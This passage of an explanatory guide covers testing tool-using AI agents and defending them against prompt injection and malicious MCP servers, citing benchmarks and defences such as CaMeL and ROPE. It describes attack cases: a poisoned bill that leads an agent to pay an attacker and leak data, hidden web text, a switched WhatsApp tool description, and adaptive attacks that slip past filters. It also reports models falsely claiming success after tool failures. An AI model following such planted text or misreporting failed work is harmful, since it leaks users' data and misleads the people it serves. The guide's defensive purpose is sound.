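Gurram measured the effect of a single early error. After the model wrote its first command, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, it replaced London with Manchester, so the agent received the weather for Manchester. Seven models did each task with and without the change, for a total of 1,085 pairs of runs. The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. Among pairs in which the altered command ran and no command broke its schema, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the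 command with the correct argument.

With three language models as judges, the measured rise on the same pairs was only 2.5 points, because the judges' reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the altered arguments produced a rise of only 0.6 points, because the model almost never ran a tool and there were almost no arguments to alter.

### Making tools fail on purpose

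Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze around such faults. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds. The tool either returns an error message or returns wrong data in the correct format, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault either disappears when the agent tries again or stays. Most tasks offer another route around a broken tool. Where there is none, the right response to a permanent fault is to stop. The researchers repeated the faulty runs with a prompt that warned of failing tools and explained how to recover. Success rates for three of the nine models were:

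| Model | No fault | Error message, temporary | Error message, permanent | Wrong data, temporary | Wrong data, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| *with warning* | | *75.5%* | *39.5%* | *27.8%* | *25.3%* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| *with warning* | | *65.3%* | *42.5%* | *43.3%* | *34.0%* |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
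| *with warning* | | *44.3%* | *25.3%* | *9.3%* | *9.0%* |

Wrong data did far more harm than error messages did. The warning is easy to add to a prompt and helped the two stronger models a good deal, but most runs with wrong data failed even with it. A harness can catch a negative stock count with one line of code, which is safer than relying on the model to notice it. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on runs without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery, though six models give only a rough trend.

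*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), by contrast, tests whether an agent reports a tool's result even when it contradicts what the model probably remembers. In 750 questions on subjects such as finance and medicine, the tool returns a contradictory value, such as an unexpected share price. Another 250 questions need no tool. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86.3% of the cases that required one. Most of its failures were missing calls (11.8%). It ignored a result in 1.7% of cases and added invented details in 0.1%.

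Another failure is calling a tool when none is needed. Llama-3.1-70B did this on 78% of the questions that needed no tool, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, never did. A test can detect this failure only if it includes such questions.

An instruction that improves one of these scores could lower the other. The instruction "Always trust the tool" suits ToolFailBench but would be harmful in ToolMaze, where the agent has to reject some results. A developer who adds a warning about faulty tools should therefore also check that the agent still accepts surprising but correct results.

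An agent should report a failure that it can't fix. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 requests, each with the record of a tool failure that made the request impossible to complete. In 22.8% of the answers, the model claimed a success that had not happened. An instruction to be open about failures lowered this to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%, and the share of useful answers rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

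The 22.8% depends heavily on the mix of requests. In the first three models tested, the rate of false claims reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and was close to zero when the user applied no pressure. The test has no requests in which the tool worked, so it can't show whether the four fields make an agent report failures that never happened.

### Testing one's own agent

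Public scores describe other people's tools and policies, so a developer needs a test built from the agent's own work. A practical version looks like this:

1. Collect 100 tasks from real use. In about 20 of them, the right behaviour should be to call nothing, ask a question or refuse.
2. Write down the required final state, any arguments that matter, and facts the answer must contain. Prescribe an order only where it matters. Have a second person solve each task from the request alone, because reference answers are often wrong. Gurram found that 38% of the stored call sequences contradicted the request.
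3. Give every run a fresh copy of the data, and log every command, result and answer.
4. Let ordinary code check the state and the arguments. Use a language model only to judge wording, and never let it overrule a failed check.
5. Run each task eight times.
6. Repeat the tasks with a temporary error, a permanent error and wrong data, changing one tool at a time.
7. Read the logs of all failures and of some successes, since graders also pass runs that failed.

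The nine failures need different denominators:

| Count | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Malformed commands, invented tools | All commands the model wrote |
| Wrong tools, wrong arguments | Commands that ran |
| Missing calls | Tasks that need a tool |
| Needless calls | Tasks that need none |
| Wrong order | Tasks in which order matters |
| Ignored errors | Errors that tools returned |
| Claimed results that no tool returned | Final answers |

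Empty replies and malformed commands count as agent failures. If the test server crashes, the tester should repeat the run and report how often the server crashed.

Eight runs per task is a compromise. If an agent fails a task 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27% in three runs, 57% in eight and 90% in 22. The extra runs are worthwhile for commands that move money or delete data.

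With 100 tasks, the uncertainty is wide. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Tasks solved out of 100, one run each | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 40–60% |
| 80 | 71–87% |
| 90 | 83–94% |
| 98 | 93–99% |
| 100 | 96–100% |

An agent that made no wrong charges in 100 test tasks could still make one in nearly 4% of future tasks. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many tasks. Even with about 750 tasks, Soni's interval for Grok 4.3 runs from 83.7% to 88.6%.

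Running 100 tasks eight times each gives 800 results, but they are not all independent, because runs of the same task tend to end alike. Using 800 as the sample size in the formula would make the confidence interval too narrow. The tester can instead draw 100 tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, keep all eight runs of each, and recalculate the score. After several thousand draws, the range spanned by the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. Hoang used this method with whole conversations.

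To compare two versions of an agent, a tester should run both on the same tasks and count only the tasks where their results differ. Suppose a new tool description fixes eight tasks and breaks three, which raises the score by five points. If the change made no real difference, a split at least this uneven among eleven tasks would occur 23% of the time.

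## Protecting the agent from hostile text and hostile plugins

The tests described so far cover faulty tools and documents, but not hostile ones. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a tool definition, and a model that reads them may follow them as though its user had written them.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a poorly written program pastes it into its own command and runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models may never have an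 equivalent fix.

A harness marks which part of the input came from the user and which from a tool, but the markers are tokens in the same stream, and the model predicts its next token from all of them. Training can make a model more likely to ignore instructions in a web page, but nothing inside the model enforces the distinction between user text and tool text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that someone without privileges can trick a model into using its own. He advises builders to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to use ordinary code to limit what the agent can then do.

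### Paying the wrong bill

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, give an example from a simulated bank. A user asks an agent running GPT-4o-mini to pay the bill in a certain file. An attacker has altered the file, and the run goes like this:

1. The request names the file but not the payee or the amount.
2. The agent reads the file, and the harness adds its contents to the model's input.
3. The bill now lists a fee of one cent, payable to the attacker's account. It also asks for a payment reference that includes the user's favourite food, which appears in the transaction history.
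4. The agent makes the payment and reports that it has settled the bill.

The payment command is valid, and the agent did roughly what the user asked. Losing a cent or revealing a taste for pizza does little harm, but the same reference line could have contained an account balance.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. In this example, the private data is the transaction history, the untrusted text is the bill, and the payment reference carries the data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak, but a hijacked agent could still delete files or pay an attacker.

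### How hostile text and code get in

Any tool result can contain hostile text. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. The researchers hid text in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a software guide. The agent read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's project, and sent them to the researchers by opening their website in its browser.

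Tool definitions are riskier in one respect, because the model reads them even if it never calls the tool. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an attack that the company Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. A user had connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a second, hostile server. The hostile server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description made the agent fetch the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server and pass them on. The WhatsApp server itself was not compromised, and the user received no warning.

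MCP keeps servers from reading each other's messages, but all their definitions and results go into the model's input. Each added server therefore puts the others at risk. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) cites a test by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in which attacks on an agent with five servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. The article doesn't name the model or the attacks, so readers can infer little about any particular agent from this figure. A hostile server can also give its tool the same name as a trusted one, and according to the NSA some clients can't tell the two tools apart.

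A malicious package puts its code directly on the user's machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test package. A malicious skill may need no code, because the agent follows the skill's text and already has the tools to carry it out.

Attackers also target credentials. In October 2025, a breach at Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with full control of more than 3,000 hosted applications. According to MCPowered, a guide to MCP security, the containers around those applications limited the damage. AgentWiki describes an attack on the coding agent Cline that began with hostile text in the title of a bug report. An AI program for sorting reports read the title, and the attacker went on to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Users were then offered a malicious release.

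Some attacks don't need prompt injection. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, accepted unverified messages that could run any command on the developer's machine, until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw in 2025. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed on the public internet, though not all of them were necessarily vulnerable.

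### Who should guard the start command?

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how MCP starts local servers. The host starts a server by running a command from its settings. OX found that the official toolkits run whatever command the settings contain. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the toolkit returns an error only after the command has run.

OX first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a web application that let users enter settings for their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any command entered there ran on the machine that hosted the application. OX then ran commands on six companies' live services. It lists ten vulnerable products, three of which had a fix when it published. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, though it confirmed 7,374, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security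 Report*.

OX calls this a design flaw because every developer who uses the official toolkits inherits it, and most developers are not security specialists. It asked Anthropic to restrict the toolkits to commands on an approved list or in a published manifest. Anthropic replied that local servers work by starting a program, and that this was not a vulnerability because changing the settings file "requires explicit user permission". LangChain, which makes agent software, likewise told OX that checking untrusted input is the application author's job.

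Anthropic's argument applies to a programmer who adds a server to a coding agent on a personal computer, but not to GPT Researcher, where the person typing the command may be a stranger to the machine's owner. Even there, the first mistake was in the application, which passed a stranger's text to a function meant to start programs.

The coding tool Windsurf supports OX's argument better, because hostile text could lead it to run a command without a click from the user. OX found no other coding tool where this was possible, but requiring a click is weak protection when people approve nearly every request.

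OX's proposed remedy is weaker than it claims. Upsonic, one of the products on its list, already had an allow-list, but the researchers bypassed it through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`, two permitted programs that can download and run others. OX also sells software that detects this pattern. Still, its central complaint that the toolkits could do more by default is valid. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which shows that a careful builder can make up for weak defaults.

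Anthropic did not change the design but updated its guidance to urge caution with such servers. Penligent, a security company, suggests that untrusted text should never influence which program starts or its risky arguments, which is a sound rule whichever side is right.

### The NSA's guidance

The NSA's guidance, published in May 2026, covers the version of MCP that preceded the July revision. Its main criticism is that MCP leaves security to whoever builds each server. Many servers don't check who is calling, and those that do often don't distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete. An approved server can gain new abilities without the user being asked to approve them. Many servers keep such poor logs that nobody could reconstruct an attack.

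Its recommendations include the following:

- Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, and run servers for private data locally.
- Send outgoing connections through a filter that permits only listed addresses.
- Give each tool its own sandbox, with no access it doesn't need.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter or replay them.
- Treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool itself passed a review.
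- Log every call with its arguments and the identity behind it.
- Keep an inventory of servers and scan the network for unauthorised ones.

These are established security practices, but the NSA gives no measurements of how well they work for agents. A signature proves only who sent a message, so the hostile server in the WhatsApp demonstration could have signed its description correctly.

The NSA also recommends scanning outputs for forbidden keywords. David C warns against relying on this, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Tests of injection filters support the warning.

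### What MCP's login rules cover

MCP launched without rules for authorization but has since adopted OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act on their account with another. A login service issues the program a token, which the program presents with each request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it, so a billing server would reject a token stolen from a calendar server. It also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service.

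The July 2026 revision also closes a gap that matters because one agent may deal with many login services. Suppose a user starts logging in to a hostile server, and its login service redirects the user to the billing company's login page. The user logs in there, and the billing company sends the client a one-time code. The client has recorded that it is dealing with the hostile login service, so it sends the code to that service, and the attacker can try to exchange it for access to the billing account.

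Under the new rules, a login service should name itself in its response, and the client must reject a name it didn't expect. This naming is only recommended for now, so a login service that leaves its name out leaves the gap open. Clients must also keep each login service's credentials separate, according to the release announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that none of these ideas are new to web security.

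The rules help a server establish which program is calling, but they do nothing about prompt injection. An agent that has just read a hostile bill still holds a valid token. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) lists other questions that they leave open:

- which of a host's agents made a call
- whether that agent may call this tool with these arguments
- who started a chain of agents that call one another
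- what record anyone has to keep

Tigera sells a product that fills these gaps, but the list is accurate. Authorization also remains optional, as WorkOS (2026) notes.

Kale argues that the revision has created a new risk, because servers now use handles to identify stored data, and hostile text could get the agent to reveal one. A thief could use the handle only if the server fails to check who is calling.

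### Filters against an attacker who adapts

Most published tests of defences use a fixed set of hostile texts, which a filter can learn to recognise. Ma and colleagues let the attacker adapt. Over six rounds, a second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a hostile text, was told how many times it had worked, and revised it. The attacking model had no information about the defence. The researchers combined 57 tasks in banking, travel and workplace chat with the attackers' goals to make 389 test cases.

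The first seven rows below show the undefended agent and six defences that work on text. "Reminder" adds a sentence to every tool result telling the model not to follow instructions in that result, and "spotlighting" puts each result between special marks. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that delete suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a language model that does the same. The last four defences restrict the agent's actions instead.

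| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed without an attack | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 84.2% | 5.1% |
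| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, including the one-cent bill. An earlier version of the bill had addressed the agent directly, and PIGuard deleted most of it. The successful version looked like an ordinary invoice and contained no sentence that read as an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged. The agent also completed far fewer tasks because PIGuard deleted harmless text that it needed.

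The choice of model mattered more than most filters. Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models' training probably accounts for much of the difference, though the test can't separate it from other differences between the models. Even at the 1.8% rate, if 1,000 agents each faced one such attack, about 18 would carry out the attacker's instruction.

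These rates may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The attacker had only six rounds and could not reuse a text that had already worked. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence beat most prompting, training and filtering methods more than 90% of the time. However, the test did not include the flagship models of late 2026, which may resist better. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

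Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. Only four tasks were this open-ended, but the undefended agent showed the same pattern. If the user states the payee and the amount, ordinary code can check the agent's payment against them.

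### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, it builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the agent between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it can't call tools. For the bill, the program might look like this in simplified form:

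```python
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payee = quarantined_model(bill, "Which account should receive the money?")
amount = quarantined_model(bill, "How much is due?")
send_money(payee, amount)
```

The program was finished before the bill was read, so text in the bill can't add steps to it. An instruction to search the transaction history, for example, would have no effect. But the attacker could still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks every tool call against the developer's rules. A rule might require the payee's account to come from the user or a list of saved contacts. The call to `send_money` would then fail because this account came from the bill.

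The same rule blocks a legitimate bill from a new supplier, whose account number also comes from the file. This is one reason why CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, agents completed 63.2% to 89.5% of tasks without a defence. With CaMeL, they completed 26.3% to 52.6%, and no attack succeeded in more than 1.8% of cases. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest, based on other evaluations, so the loss evidently depends on the models and tasks. A low attack rate can also be misleading, since Ma and colleagues cite results from a second benchmark in which no attack on CaMeL succeeded but the agent completed no tasks.

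CaMeL is also slow. In tests reported in *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL averaged 165 seconds per task with one model and 105 with another, roughly ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a desktop computer, and the number of tokens written rose from about 13,000 to 456,000, mainly because the plan had to allow in advance for everything that might appear on the screen.

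An agent can't plan its actions in advance for some requests. If the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list, it has to read the list to learn what to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defences and reports that most can't support such tasks.

ROPE checks only where the sensitive arguments of a call come from and lets the model plan as it goes. In the table, it reduces task completion by 7 to 11 points, much less than CaMeL does. On the second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE in 2.9% of cases. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also created ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

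### Pinned versions, signatures and narrow keys

A harness can defend against changed definitions by storing a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves the tool. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the definition's text. If it later changes, the harness disables the tool and asks the user to approve it again. This check would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it can't detect a change to a remote server's code if the definition stays the same.

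For local packages, a developer can pin the exact versions of the server and all its dependencies. This keeps a malicious release from installing automatically, but it also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates. Signatures prove that a release came from the holder of a certain key, but they would be little help in a case like Cline's if the thief could also sign releases. Registry reviews vary in quality, as OX's test package showed.

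Credentials determine how much a successful attack can do. The NSA describes users who gave GitHub's MCP server access to all their repositories, public and private. Hostile tools could then copy private content into a public repository. A key for a single repository would have prevented this, because GitHub would have refused the request, whatever the model wrote. Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't help while an attacker is influencing the agent, because the agent gets a fresh key whenever it needs one. Dhamsania also advises fetching keys at each call instead of keeping them in a server's memory.

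These defences differ in what they can promise:

| Defence | What it guarantees | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model training, reminders, spotlighting | Nothing; it lowers the odds | Any wording that happens to work |
| Injection filters | Nothing; they lower the odds | Hostile text that looks like ordinary data |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | False values that the rules allow, false statements in the answer |
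| Pinned definition or package | The text or code is the version that the user approved | Harm that was already in it, changes on a remote server |
| Signature | The release came from the holder of the key | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
| Registry review | Nothing; it lowers the odds | Whatever the reviewers miss |
| Narrow credential | The service refuses anything outside its limits | Misuse within those limits |

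The guarantees also assume that the software behind them has no flaws of its own.

### Splitting the billing agent

David C passes on a rule of thumb for using these guarantees: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Suppose the billing agent also answers customers' emails. Anyone can send it one, so the model that reads them should have no more power than a stranger. It can still be useful if it has no tools and may only fill in a form:

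```json
{"request": "send_copy", "invoice": "INV-118"}
```

Constrained decoding limits `request` to three values, "send_copy", "dispute" and "other", and `invoice` to the pattern of an invoice number. Ordinary code then acts on the form. For "send_copy", it sends the invoice to the address already on file for that customer, never to an address from the email. Even if a hostile email fooled the model completely, it could only send a customer a copy of their own invoice or open a false dispute. The code should limit how often either can happen. Anything the form can't express goes to a person under "other", so the company gives up some automation for this protection.
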